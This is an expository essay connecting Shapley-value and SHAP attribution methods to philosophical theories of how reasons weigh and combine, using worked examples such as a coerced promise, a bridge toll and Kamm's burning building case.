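# Shapley values and other attribution methods as measures of how much each reason weighed in a model's choice

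## What does it mean to say how much a reason weighed in a model's choice?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a credit rating or the probability of an answer. They split the output into numbers, one for each input, and the people who use them read each number as that input's contribution. One leading family uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The inputs might be income and debt in a lending model, or the facts a user puts in a prompt to a language model. In the second case, the numbers look like what philosophers call the weights of the reasons for and against an act, but it is less clear how far the resemblance goes.

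Suppose Ruth asks a language model whether she should spend Saturday helping a friend move house. Her prompt contains three facts: she promised him she would, he got the promise by threatening to pass on a secret, and he needs the help because he has hurt his back. The model recommends that she go. How much did the promise weigh in that recommendation?

### Three claims about "she promised"

Someone who calls the promise a reason for the recommendation could mean that it is a good reason for Ruth to go. Philosophers call a fact that really counts for or against an act a normative reason. Whether the promise is a normative reason is a question for ethics, and nothing about the model bears on it. The promise may well not be one, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* notes, coercion may "disable" a promise, preventing it from being a reason at all.

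A different claim is that the model took the promise to count in favour of going, and that this guided its recommendation. The promise would then be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls a motivating reason, whether or not it was a good one.

Or the speaker may mean only that the output depended on the promise. If that sentence were removed from the prompt, the recommendation would change, or at least become less likely. This makes the promise an explanatory reason, one that helps explain the output.

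In people too, one of these claims can be true while another is false, as the encyclopedia's entry on action shows with the example of Othello. He has no normative reason to kill Desdemona, who is innocent. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His jealousy also explains the killing, but he does not treat it as a consideration in favour of killing her. The gap between explanatory and motivating reasons may be wider in a language model. For example, the word "promised" might change the model's advice because it makes the prompt resemble advice columns in which the columnist tells people to keep their word. The output would then depend on the promise, but that would not show that the model took the promise to favour anything.

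Attribution methods alter inputs, or calculate how the output would respond to small alterations, and then divide the change among the inputs. Their scores therefore directly measure only how much the output depends on each input. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reach a related conclusion on different grounds. They argue that an effective explanation of a decision has to supply motivating reasons, and that after-the-fact methods such as SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for any model, fail to do so. In their view, these methods supply normative reasons at most.

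The negative half of that claim seems right. The "at most" needs care, because one of their own examples suggests that a score can fall short even of this. They imagine an algorithm that allocates donor organs by fair and accepted criteria, except that driving a red sports car lowers a patient's chances by a tenth. (They use it to argue that people can understand an algorithm perfectly and still not trust it.) An accurate attribution would give the car a negative score, even though the car is no reason at all to withhold an organ. The score would show that the algorithm's output depends on the car, without showing whether that dependence is justified.

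Philosophers disagree about what it is to act for a reason. On Donald Davidson's account, long the dominant one, an agent acts for a reason when a belief and a desire-like attitude cause the act "in the right way". Jonathan Dancy and others deny that reasons are mental states and hold that the reason is the fact, or supposed fact, that the agent takes to favour the act and could use as a premise in her reasoning. To show that a language model chose in the light of the promise, both camps would probably ask for much the same evidence. They would want to know that something in the model represents the promise as a promise, that the model treats it as favouring going, and that this treatment, rather than some side effect of the wording, produces the recommendation. Deleting a sentence and watching the output does not by itself establish any of these.

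Deletion can also miss a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who vacuums early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If either reason would have been enough, removing one doesn't change what she does, even though she acted for both. Similarly, the friend's bad back might be enough to produce "go" without the promise. A graded measure, such as the probability of the recommendation, detects some of these reasons when a yes-or-no measure would not. In the vacuuming example, the noise will also disturb a second, considerate neighbour, and the person may give this some weight and vacuum anyway. She does not act for that reason, but arguably it still guides her. A measure of motivating weight therefore also has to cover considerations that were outweighed.

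### Do language models have motivating reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether reasons guide a language model's outputs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that they do not, and that probabilistic mappings from input to output, learned from data, fully characterise what the model does. He considers the functionalist reply, roughly that playing the right role is all there is to having a mental state, and finds it insufficient to establish genuine agency. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons already. It uses a modest standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, weak reasons-responsiveness, which requires that in at least one alternative situation the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act accordingly.

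Tests on inputs and outputs can check half of the Fischer and Ravizza condition, that the advice changes when the facts change. The other half is the requirement to "recognise" reasons. Without it, a spam filter would meet the condition, since its verdict also changes when the facts change.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the outputs of black-box models and the tools for explaining them are better understood as causal explanations than as reason explanations. If reason explanations cite causes or dispositions, it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground the attitude of taking something to count in favour of a choice. If they are interpretations, they have to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer questions about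 why something seemed worth doing, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff concludes that black-box models and the tools for explaining them do not meet these conditions.

The argument looks strongest for a system like a loan classifier, which cannot explain its choices when asked. A language model will answer such questions, but Graff's condition includes accuracy, so a fluent answer is not enough. Researchers have to test by experiment whether the model's choices depend on each reason as much as the model reports.

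Evidence from inside the model would help more than scores or answers. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes to interpret networks through a formal theory of reasons. It cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued at a 2025 conference that interpretability research should describe systems by their propositional attitudes, that is, by sentences stating their goals and models of the world. He added that the field had no broad and reliable techniques for finding these attitudes.

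Keshet and a defender of machine reasons could agree on every attribution score for Ruth's case and still disagree about whether the model had reasons, so the scores can't settle their dispute. The defender would still need to know how much each consideration mattered to the model's choice, and the scores can measure that. Whether they measure it correctly is a separate problem, much of which has nothing to do with minds.

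### General importance and contribution in the case at hand

The question "How much does need matter to this model?" can mean two things, and a simple rule can show the difference. Suppose Ruth consults a rule about which of two people to help on Saturday. The rule grades each person's need in whole numbers, multiplies the difference between the grades by 3, and counts the result towards helping the needier person. The 3 is the coefficient, and it is the same in every case.

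If both people need help equally badly, need contributes 3 × 0 = 0 to the choice between them. If one of them is 2 steps worse off, need contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The rule gives need a weight of 3 in both cases, but need doesn't help decide the first. The 3 describes the rule in general, while the 0 or the 6 describes how much need contributed to a particular choice.

Published explanations do not always separate what changing a reason would do from how much that reason contributed to the actual choice. Babic and colleagues describe how LIME, another well-known method, explains a refused loan. It fits a simple linear model that reproduces the refusal for that one applicant. The explanation usually consists of that model's coefficients, in the form "had your income been so much higher, you would have received the loan". This describes the effect of a change in income but does not measure how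 much of the actual refusal came from income. The coefficients also don't describe the original model in general, since another applicant would get a different set.

Philosophers mostly weigh a reason within a particular case, and some give it zero weight when the options tie on it. The encyclopedia's article on weighing describes a case from Frances Kamm in which you have promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way, see a child in a burning building. You could save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand by and watch. Compared with saving the child, avoiding the burns is a very weighty reason to stand by, and the article assigns it 500 units, for illustration only. Compared with going to the café, it has no weight, because you avoid the burns either way. Your aversion to burns is the same in both comparisons, but the alternative to standing by is different.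 A score for how much a reason weighed in one of a model's choices is also relative to a comparison, which has to be specified before anyone can compute the score.

### From a recommendation to a list of credits

For facts in a prompt, the natural comparison is with a prompt that lacks them. We also need to choose which number to explain, which we can call the choice score. It could be the probability *p* that the model recommends going, which a researcher can estimate by running the same prompt many times. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are more convenient because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability already near 0 or 1 can hardly move any closer to it, even when a strong consideration is added. Log-odds of 0 mean an even split, positive values favour going and negative values favour staying at home. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of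 about 88%.

Now let *S* be any set of the considerations, and let *v*(*S*) be the choice score when the prompt contains only the considerations in *S*, minus the score when it contains none of them. By definition *v* of the empty set is 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is evenly split when it knows none of the three facts, and that it then behaves as follows:

- with the promise alone, *v* = 2;
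- with the friend's need alone, *v* = 1;
- with the promise and the need, *v* = 3;
- with the promise and the threat, *v* = 0;
- with all three facts, *v* = 1.

A credit is the share of the choice score that an attribution method assigns to one consideration. Credits are additive when they sum to the whole, which here means the credits for promise, threat and need add up to 1. SHAP credits are additive by design.

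Additivity is a weak requirement because many lists of credits satisfy it. For example, the credits for the promise, the threat and the need could be 0, 0 and 1, or 2, −2 and 1, and both lists sum to 1. Babic and colleagues make this point about LIME and SHAP in general, saying that each gives one way the features could add up to the prediction. Shapley values give a single list by averaging over the orders in which the considerations might enter. Whether that list should be called the weights depends on what the averaging does.

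Additive credits also don't require an additive choice rule. A rule is additive when each consideration shifts the score by the same amount whatever else is present. The invented model's rule isn't additive, because the promise adds 2 when nobody has made a threat and nothing when somebody has, but its credits can still sum to the total.

Even if the credits sum to the choice score, they may not be the weights of the model's reasons, where weight means how much a consideration directly matters. Fogal and Risberg (2023), in *The weight of reasons*, analyse the weight of a normative reason as the amount of support it provides for an option. A credit has at least the right shape to be the model's counterpart of this, since its sign gives the direction and its size gives the amount. But Fogal and Risberg leave open whether real numbers can represent support properly, and other philosophers doubt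 that reasons behave enough like physical weights for the comparison to be useful. Log-odds produce numbers automatically, so having numbers is no evidence that they measure weight.

### Why the structure of good reasons matters to a descriptive measure

The philosophy of good reasons matters here because a model's choice rule can treat coercion as cancelling a promise. Whether coercion really does so is a question for ethics, while attribution describes only what the model did. In the invented model, once the threat is in the prompt, the promise makes no difference. Without the promise, the threat makes no difference either, so let *v* be 0 for the threat alone and 1 for the threat and the need together.

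A second model treats the threat as an ordinary reason against going. Its rule is additive, with 2 for the promise, −2 for the threat and 1 for the need. On Ruth's full prompt it gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, the same score as the model that cancels the promise. The two models also agree on the promise alone, on the promise with the threat, and on the promise with the need. They differ when the friend made his threat and Ruth refused to promise anything. The cancelling model then gives 1, in favour of going, because he needs the help, while the additive model gives −1, in favour of staying at home.

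The credits 2, −2 and 1 accurately describe what each fact did in the additive model. For the cancelling model, they would wrongly give the promise force in this case and count the threat as a reason against going. The credits 0, 0 and 1 fit the cancelling model better, since only the need directly favoured either option. But they suggest that the threat had no effect, when deleting it would raise the score from 1 to 3. In the philosophers' terms, the threat mattered without having weight, and it is not obvious how a single number per consideration could record that.

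## How do the weights of reasons combine, according to philosophers?

Philosophers traditionally picture reasons as combining on a pair of scales. Each reason has one magnitude and goes in one of two pans, for an act or against it, and the heavier pan wins. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, separates three assumptions in this picture. The first is that an act's status, for example as permissible, depends only on how the two pans compare. The second is that each reason has its weight before it goes on the scale and keeps that weight in every situation. The third is that the total in a pan is the sum of the weights in it. Most objections are to the second and third assumptions.

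With more than two options, the standard version compares them in pairs. An option is permissible if no alternative has weightier reasons for it, and required if it is the only permissible one. So someone with two job offers may stay in her current job only if her reasons for staying are at least as weighty as her reasons for taking either offer.

### The case for adding

Nair, in *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, describes a case in which comparing reasons one at a time gives the wrong answer. A cinema and a restaurant stand on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Neither the film nor the meal alone would be worth the toll, but the two together are. Nair gives the toll a strength of 25, the film 20 and the meal 15, so the film and the meal outweigh the toll only when their strengths are added, making 35. Any account of what to do here has to combine the two reasons for crossing before comparing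 them with the toll, and adding is the simplest way to do so.

Evidence combines in the same way. Your friend remembers from a textbook that a certain bird has black feathers. You remember from a nature documentary and a travel guide that its feathers are white. The textbook may be better evidence than either of your sources alone but worse than the two together.

For evidence, probability theory can explain why strengths should add. Suppose the feathers are either black or white, your friend's memory is 3 times as likely if they are black, and each of your two memories is twice as likely if they are white. If the memories are independent of one another given the true colour, the ratios for white multiply to 2 × 2 = 4, which is more than 3. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, giving about 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for white against 1.1 for black. Adding the strengths in this way requires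 independence. If the travel guide's author took the colour from the documentary, your second memory adds little. Nair reports a general result that the strengths of suitably independent reasons for belief add together.

### Atomism and holism

Jonathan Dancy, whom Tucker quotes, objects that a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram in any company, whereas one consideration can affect the weight of another. His target is atomism, the view that a fact that is a reason in one situation is a reason in every situation, on the same side and with the same weight. Holism denies this. Dancy holds that a fact can gain or lose weight, stop being a reason, or even change sides. That someone enjoys an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason not to help. (Some other holists reject this last example.)

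Holists classify the features responsible for such changes by their effects. An enabler makes a fact a reason when it otherwise wouldn't be one. A creature's sentience may do this for its wellbeing, which would explain why we have a reason to benefit a beaver but not a bacterium. A disabler stops a fact from being a reason, as coercion may do to a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares enablers and disablers to an on/off switch, and amplifiers and attenuators to a dimmer. For example, a person's need for help is a reason to help her. That reason is weightier if you are the only one around (an amplifier) and less weighty if she got into trouble through her own fault (an attenuator). Being the only one around isn't itself a reason to help, since it doesn't favour doing anything unless somebody needs something.

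Tucker argues that the scales can accommodate all of this. He gives each reason a default weight, which it has apart from any particular situation, and an embedded weight, which it has after the situation's conditions and modifiers are applied. Only the embedded weights go on the scale. A promise might have a default weight of 25 but an embedded weight of 0 because somebody extorted it. Following Garrett Cullity, he adds that physical weight also depends on surroundings. Objects weigh less in space, and a person weighs slightly less when the Moon is overhead. A limited number of such factors determine an object's weight, and Tucker thinks the same is true of reasons.

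Dancy goes further and thinks that reasons depend on context in too many ways for any finite set of principles to capture, a view called particularism. The examples don't establish a claim that strong, because they involve factors like coercion and fault, which recur across cases and seem to work the same way each time.

Holism's most widely accepted support comes from partiality. A man can save either his wife or two strangers, and most people think he may save his wife. If every life gives him an equal reason, his marriage has to make up the difference. It could be an additional reason, at least as weighty as a stranger's life, or it could amplify his reason to save her. Tucker argues that it amplifies his reason. If the marriage were an additional reason, the husband would have to think that his wife alone is not worth two strangers, but that he would also lose his marriage, which Tucker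 finds comically awkward. If the marriage is an amplifier, he has one concern, his wife, and it is greater because of who she is to him. This seems right about how a good husband thinks. It is weaker evidence about what makes his act permissible, because the two could differ, and Tucker himself doesn't claim to have settled the question.

### Outweighing, disabling and excluding

A reason can lose because a weightier reason opposes it, or because something disables it. Nair illustrates the difference with testimony. Suppose John, who is generally reliable, tells you that water is H₂O, and Sam, who is even more reliable, tells you that it isn't. Sam's word outweighs John's, but John's is still some evidence. Now suppose that instead of Sam, Sally tells you that John is unreliable about chemistry. Her testimony undermines the connection between John's word and the conclusion, without giving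 you any reason to think that water isn't H₂O. Epistemologists say that Sam's testimony rebuts John's and Sally's undercuts it. Undercutting is the counterpart of disabling.

The verdict in a single case may not show whether a reason has been outweighed or undercut, but adding another reason can. The toll outweighs the film and outweighs the meal, but it doesn't outweigh both together, because an outweighed reason keeps its weight and can combine with others. Nair observes that, by contrast, there appear to be no cases in which something undercuts each of two reasons but fails to undercut them together. If a friend extorts two promises from you with one threat, and the threat undercuts each of them, the two promises together give you no reason either. Nair admits that such generalisations are difficult to prove, but counterexamples are at least hard to find.

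John McDowell's account of virtue would treat some cases of outweighing as cases of disabling. On his view, when eating a third doughnut would be gluttonous, the requirement to refrain silences the reasons for eating it, so a virtuous person's enjoyment no longer counts in favour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, and the objection is a good one. If the reasons for eating the doughnut are narrowly outweighed, that creates the requirement to refrain, which then strips them of all their weight even though they were almost strong enough to justify eating it.

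Joseph Raz proposed another kind of defeat, in which a reason keeps its full weight but is excluded by a second reason. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose you promise your partner that you will decide how to spend a bonus by considering only what is best for your daughter, and then you notice an espresso machine that you would very much enjoy. The promise is a reason not to buy the machine for your own enjoyment, but it isn't a reason against buying the machine as such. Your enjoyment still favours the purchase as strongly as before, so the promise is neither a disabler nor an attenuator.

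Evidence again offers a parallel. If you learn that somebody slipped a hallucinogen into your coffee, the apparent pink elephant you see stops being evidence of an elephant. The case is different for a pilot who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns there is a 50% chance that lack of oxygen is impairing her reasoning. Her calculations still prove that she has enough fuel, but on one interpretation, the news about oxygen excludes them, so she must not rely on them even though they are correct.

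If some reasons are exclusionary, people should sometimes act against the balance of reasons. Suppose your daughter is already so happy that nothing you buy will affect her much. The balance of reasons may then strongly favour the espresso machine, but your promise still requires you to spend the money on her. Raz considers this implication a merit of his account, while Ruth Chang and others consider it a defect. People who take such promises seriously will probably agree with Raz about what you should do, but they could also say that the promise is just an ordinary, weighty reason to spend the money on your daughter, so the example alone doesn't show that the promise is an exclusionary reason.

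Daniel Whiting raises a different doubt. The machine's price can be your reason for not buying it. An exclusionary reason would have to be your reason for not acting on a particular motive, such as the enjoyment you expect from the machine. Whiting thinks nobody can refrain, for a reason, from acting on a particular motive, and if so, exclusionary reasons are not genuine reasons. Sophie Keeling replies that if we have enough control over our beliefs for them to count as rational or irrational, we have the same sort of control over which reasons we act on. This won't persuade someone who thinks that beliefs can be irrational even though we have no control over them.

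### Kagan's additive fallacy

If reasons had fixed weights and always added, philosophers could measure any factor's weight by subtraction, comparing the verdicts on two cases that differ only in that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) describes the best-known argument of this form, which James Rachels made in 1975. A man sets out to drown his cousin. In one version he does it, and in the other he finds the cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither version seems morally worse. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally here, and therefore can't matter between active and passive euthanasia either.

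Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these contrast arguments and holds that they rely on an unstated assumption of additivity. Rachels may be right about the drowning cases, but extending his conclusion to euthanasia requires assuming that the difference between killing and letting die contributes the same amount whatever accompanies it. Both drowning cases involve a man who wants his cousin dead, and a doctor's motives are usually very different. If the importance of killing depends on motive, or on whether the victim wants to die, the drowning cases support no conclusion about euthanasia. Arguments in the other direction have the same problem, because a factor that makes a large difference in one pair of cases may make none in the next.

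Brown's paper includes a numerical way to see this, using a Kantian view about happiness. On this view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and worse for a vicious person to be. Suppose we value the four possibilities as follows:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4 | 1 |
| Vicious | −2 | 0 |

Happiness raises the value by 3 in the first row and lowers it by 2 in the second, so happiness can't have the same value in both.

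Brown shows that these values can still be sums. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each entails the weaker claim "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that common part twice. If we use claims that don't overlap, the values add up. We can give −3 to "vicious or unhappy", 0 to "vicious or happy", 3 to "virtuous or unhappy" and 1 to "virtuous or happy". The last three are true of a virtuous and happy person, and 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. All but "virtuous or unhappy" are true of a vicious and happy person, and −3 + 0 + 1 = −2. The sums for the other two cells also match the table, and we could find such numbers for any values in it.

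Even so, the contrast argument fails, and Brown suggests calling the mistake the "naive additive fallacy". The numbers that add up belong to claims like "she is virtuous or unhappy", which nobody would offer as a reason for anything, and happiness still contributes no fixed amount.

### Heat, rain and pain

Simple Addition is the view that the weights of reasons for the same option always add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers universally reject it because of two kinds of counterexample.

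In an example from John Horty, you are deciding whether to go for an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Either could be enough by itself to keep you at home, yet with both you might conclude that you should run. Henry Prakken imagines a jogger who finds the combination so pleasant that it becomes a reason to go.

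Pieces of evidence can cancel each other in this way even when each is strong. In an example from Nair, John and Bill dislike each other and avoid going to the same parties. Suppose there is a 10% chance that only John comes to this week's party, a 10% chance that only Bill comes, and a 1% chance that both do. The initial probability that exactly one comes is 20%. Learning that John is coming raises this to 10/11, or about 91%, and so does learning that Bill is coming, but learning both lowers it to 0.

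The second kind of counterexample involves overlap. One reason not to shoot Vic is that it would cause him pain. Another is that it would cause him severe pain. Neither holds only because of the other, but adding their weights would count some of the pain twice. In *"Adding Up" Reasons*, Nair quotes a similar example from Itai Sher, in which a medical treatment would prolong your life by at least one year and also by at least two years. Both facts favour the treatment, but the second already includes the first.

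### Which reasons add up

Defenders of addition reply that these examples add the wrong reasons. Heat and rain are derivative reasons, which are reasons only because of their connection with some other reason. They count against running because they make it miserable, and the misery is fundamental, or at least closer to it. We can get the right answer by asking how miserable the run would be in hot rain, without adding anything. Josh Gert, Garrett Cullity, and Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar have offered versions of this reply.

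Nair supports it with a variation on the toll case. Suppose the film has only one showing and the restaurant only one seating, both at the same time. Each is still a reason to cross the bridge, but together they are no stronger than separately. The distinction between derivative and fundamental reasons explains why. The film and the meal are derivative reasons, since they are reasons to cross only because crossing is a means to enjoying them, and you can't enjoy both.

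But Nair recognises that this reply may also rule out adding in the original case, where adding gave the right answer. The film and the meal were derivative reasons to cross there too. The film fundamentally supports watching the film, and the meal fundamentally supports eating it. These are different acts, so if only fundamental reasons for the same act add up, we can no longer explain the case that made adding attractive. Nair suggests that reasons for different acts may add when the agent can do both. When doing one makes the other harder, he suggests weighting the sum by the probability of doing the second given the first. He presents this as a next step, and the details are still to be worked out.

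Tucker's proposal, Restricted Addition, deals with the toll more neatly. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, it holds that reasons always add when four conditions are met:

- All conditions and modifiers stay fixed. A promise can't enter the sum with the weight it would have had without coercion, or a person's need with the weight it would have had if other helpers had been around.
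- The reasons don't overlap. Tucker compares a phone on a scale with the phone's processor. Both objects are on the scale, but the total isn't the weight of the phone plus the weight of the processor. Where overlap is unavoidable, he subtracts whatever the sum has counted twice.
- The reasons are fundamental, so that misery goes into the sum and heat and rain do not.
- They are reasons for a maximal option, which specifies everything about the agent's response that she controls and that could affect its status. "Cross the bridge" isn't maximal, because it leaves open what she does on the other side. "Cross, see the film and then have dinner" comes much closer.

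In the original toll case, one option is to cross, see the film and have dinner. The enjoyment of the film supports that option with a weight of 20 and the enjoyment of the meal with a weight of 15. Together they outweigh the 25 for staying at home and keeping the money. When the film and the dinner clash, that option doesn't exist. You can cross for the film, with a weight of 20, or for the meal, with a weight of 15, and staying at home outweighs either. The same principle gives the right result in both versions, without an additional rule about which reasons may combine.

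Diminishing returns look like a harder case for Restricted Addition. Suppose a benefit to Bert has a weight of 10 when only Bert can benefit, and likewise for Ernie, but the total is 18 when both can benefit. The two benefits are fundamental and don't overlap, yet their separate weights add up to 20. Tucker replies that each benefit attenuates the other, so each has an embedded weight of 9 when they occur together, and 9 + 9 = 18. His reply requires that a single fact can be both a reason and a modifier of another reason, which some holists deny.

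Dalia Drai objects that such moves are too easy, because a defender of addition with enough freedom to posit default weights, conditions and modifiers could escape any counterexample. Tucker answers that whatever modifies a reason in one case has to modify it across a wide range of cases, so an arbitrary repair will have implausible results elsewhere.

That answers the objection that anything goes, but the total of 18 still doesn't determine the two weights. We could equally have written 10 for Bert and 8 for Ernie, or the reverse. We choose 9 and 9 because Bert and Ernie are in the same position. If the two benefits had been different in kind, say a friend's relief from pain and a stranger's education, we would have no symmetry to rely on, and we couldn't work out from the total how much of the reduction to attribute to each.

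### Justifying weight and requiring weight

Josh Gert and others argue that each reason needs two weights in a given situation, not the single weight assumed so far. A reason's justifying weight is how good it is at making an option permissible. Its requiring weight is how good it is at making a permissible option required, which it does by making the alternatives impermissible.

Frances Kamm's burning building case shows why one weight per reason may not be enough. Without the promise to meet a friend, the only options are to save the child and suffer severe burns, or to stand by. Most people think that both are permissible and that saving the child is better. If the child's life has a weight of 100, avoiding the burns must also weigh exactly 100 for both options to be permissible. If it weighed more, saving the child would be wrong, and if it weighed less, standing by would be wrong. But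 when the weights are equal, the slightest change upsets the result. If the child is holding a small dog that you would also save, the reasons for going in weigh a little more than 100. Standing by would then be wrong, but it is hard to believe that the dog makes this difference.

The problem disappears if each reason has two weights, one for justifying and one for requiring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the avoidance of burns a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, and gives the child's life 100 of each. An option is permissible when its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight behind each alternative. Saving the child is therefore permissible, since 100 is more than 5, and so is standing by, since 500 is more than 100. Standing by would remain permissible even if the dog added as much as 400 to the requiring weight on the child's side.

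A single credit for each reason could not record both its justifying weight and its requiring weight. Crediting the burns with their justifying weight of 500 would suggest that you must not save the child, and crediting them with their requiring weight of 5 would suggest that you must. Using the difference, 495, would not help either. A reason with a justifying weight of 600 and a requiring weight of 105 has the same difference, but it would make saving the child wrong, because its requiring weight exceeds the child's justifying weight of 100.

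Ruth Chang's alternative keeps a single weight. She argues that two reasons can be on a par, so that neither outweighs the other but they are not exactly equal. A small improvement breaks a tie but doesn't usually break parity, so the dog needn't make a difference. Parity is harder to reconcile with the idea that saving the child is better than standing by. If it is better, you presumably have weightier reason to do it, and the reasons for standing by are outweighed after all.

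Sergio Tenenbaum worries that the view with two weights would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Other critics point out that a theory of what is permitted and required doesn't explain which permitted option is best. Daniel Muñoz proposes ranking the permitted options by requiring weight, which puts saving the child (100) above standing by (5). Several philosophers think this ranking needs a third kind of weight.

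### Doubts about whether reasons have weights

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of reasons as having weights. John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor argue that reasons are too unlike physical objects, because adding an object to a scale can only increase the total, while adding a reason can reduce the support for an option, as rain does when it is already hot. Michael Titelbaum also rejects the analogy. Tucker replies that these critics are weighing derivative or overlapping reasons. His reply works for heat and rain, but it means that the facts people cite as reasons often can't be weighed.

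We are usually surer that an act is permissible than of how much each reason for it weighs, so Tucker proposes inferring the weights from our verdicts. Drai's main objection is that weights inferred this way can't explain how we recognise that the act is permissible, because we must already know that it is to infer them. Tucker compares weights with electrons. Scientists can see a table without first recognising the electrons in it, and they infer what electrons do from what they observe. The comparison is fair as long as the weights also yield new predictions, as electrons do in a good theory. Weights inferred from one set of cases should give the right verdicts in other cases. If they had to change with every new case, Drai would be right to call them empty.

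Even philosophers who accept that some reasons are stronger than others may doubt that numbers can represent how much stronger. Nair finds that whether numbers can do this depends partly on what reasons are. If reasons reduce to something else, such as facts about value, a theory can derive a numerical scale for their strength, but if reasons are basic, it has to assume one. Horty's theory uses no numbers and represents reasons as default rules, which support a conclusion unless something defeats them. Nair considers such views the best developed for understanding how one consideration undercuts, attenuates or intensifies another.

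## How does a Shapley value divide a choice among considerations?

The Shapley value can divide a total like Bert and Ernie's 18 even when the two benefits differ in kind. It adds the considerations one at a time, records how much each one changes the choice score, and averages each one's changes over all possible orders. Whichever of Bert's and Ernie's benefits is added first raises the score by 10 and the other raises it by 8, so each averages 9, the same as in Tucker's reply.

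### From sharing winnings to explaining predictions

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He wanted to determine what the prospect of playing a game is worth to each player when players can gain by forming coalitions. He assumed that utility is transferable, meaning roughly that a coalition can divide its gains among its members like money. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

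Statisticians used the rule well before anyone applied it to individual predictions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions proposals from 1987 and 2001 to use it in linear regression, where it measures the overall importance of a model's predictors by dividing the variation the model explains among them. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) used the rule to explain single predictions, because the general methods then available could go badly wrong when inputs were redundant.

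Those methods masked one input at a time and recorded how the output changed. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Masking either one leaves the output at 1, so both appear irrelevant, like the two sufficient reasons for vacuuming early. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead start with both inputs unknown. If each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/4. Learning that one input is 1 raises that chance to 1, a gain of 1/4, and learning the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its credit is the average of 1/4 and 0, which is 1/8.

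In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus a fixed amount for each input that is present. They argued that only Shapley values do this while satisfying three conditions they considered desirable. SHAP treats an absent input as unknown, so *v* is based on the model's average output given the known inputs. When the inputs are facts in a prompt, a researcher can instead leave out the sentence that states a fact, and this choice can affect the credits.

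### The toll case on an additive score

Nair's bridge, with a film and a restaurant on the far side, illustrates the procedure. Suppose the choice score is the log-odds that a model recommends crossing, and that the score is 0 when the model has no information about the trip. The film adds 3 to the score, the restaurant adds 3, and the toll subtracts 5. The total is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the model is more likely than not to recommend crossing.

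Three considerations can be added in six orders. If the film comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 3. If it comes second, after the toll, it raises the score from −5 to −2, and if it comes last, from −2 to 1. The change is 3 every time, so the average is 3. In the same way, the restaurant gets 3 and the toll gets −5. When a choice rule is additive, each consideration's credit is the amount it always contributes.

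Listing every order involves some repetition, because the toll makes the same difference after "film, restaurant" as after "restaurant, film". Grouping such orders together gives the usual formula. For a consideration *i* among *n* considerations,

credit of *i* = Σ (*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)).

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, *s* is the number of considerations in *S*, and *s*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *s* (with 0! = 1). The last bracket is the difference *i* makes when it joins *S*. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three considerations, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one member, and 1/3 for the set with two.

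### The toll case on the verdict

Now suppose we want to explain the model's verdict instead of its log-odds. The verdict is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. It is 1 for the film alone, the restaurant alone, the two together, and all three considerations together. It is 0 for the toll alone, the film with the toll (because 3 − 5 is negative), and the restaurant with the toll.

The changes in the verdict are as follows:

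| Order of arrival | Film | Restaurant | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, restaurant, toll | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Film, toll, restaurant | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Restaurant, film, toll | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Restaurant, toll, film | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Toll, film, restaurant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toll, restaurant, film | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

In the second row, the film changes the verdict from 0 to 1, the toll changes it back to 0, and the restaurant restores it to 1. In the fifth row, the toll leaves the verdict at 0, the film isn't enough to change it, and the restaurant then changes it to 1.

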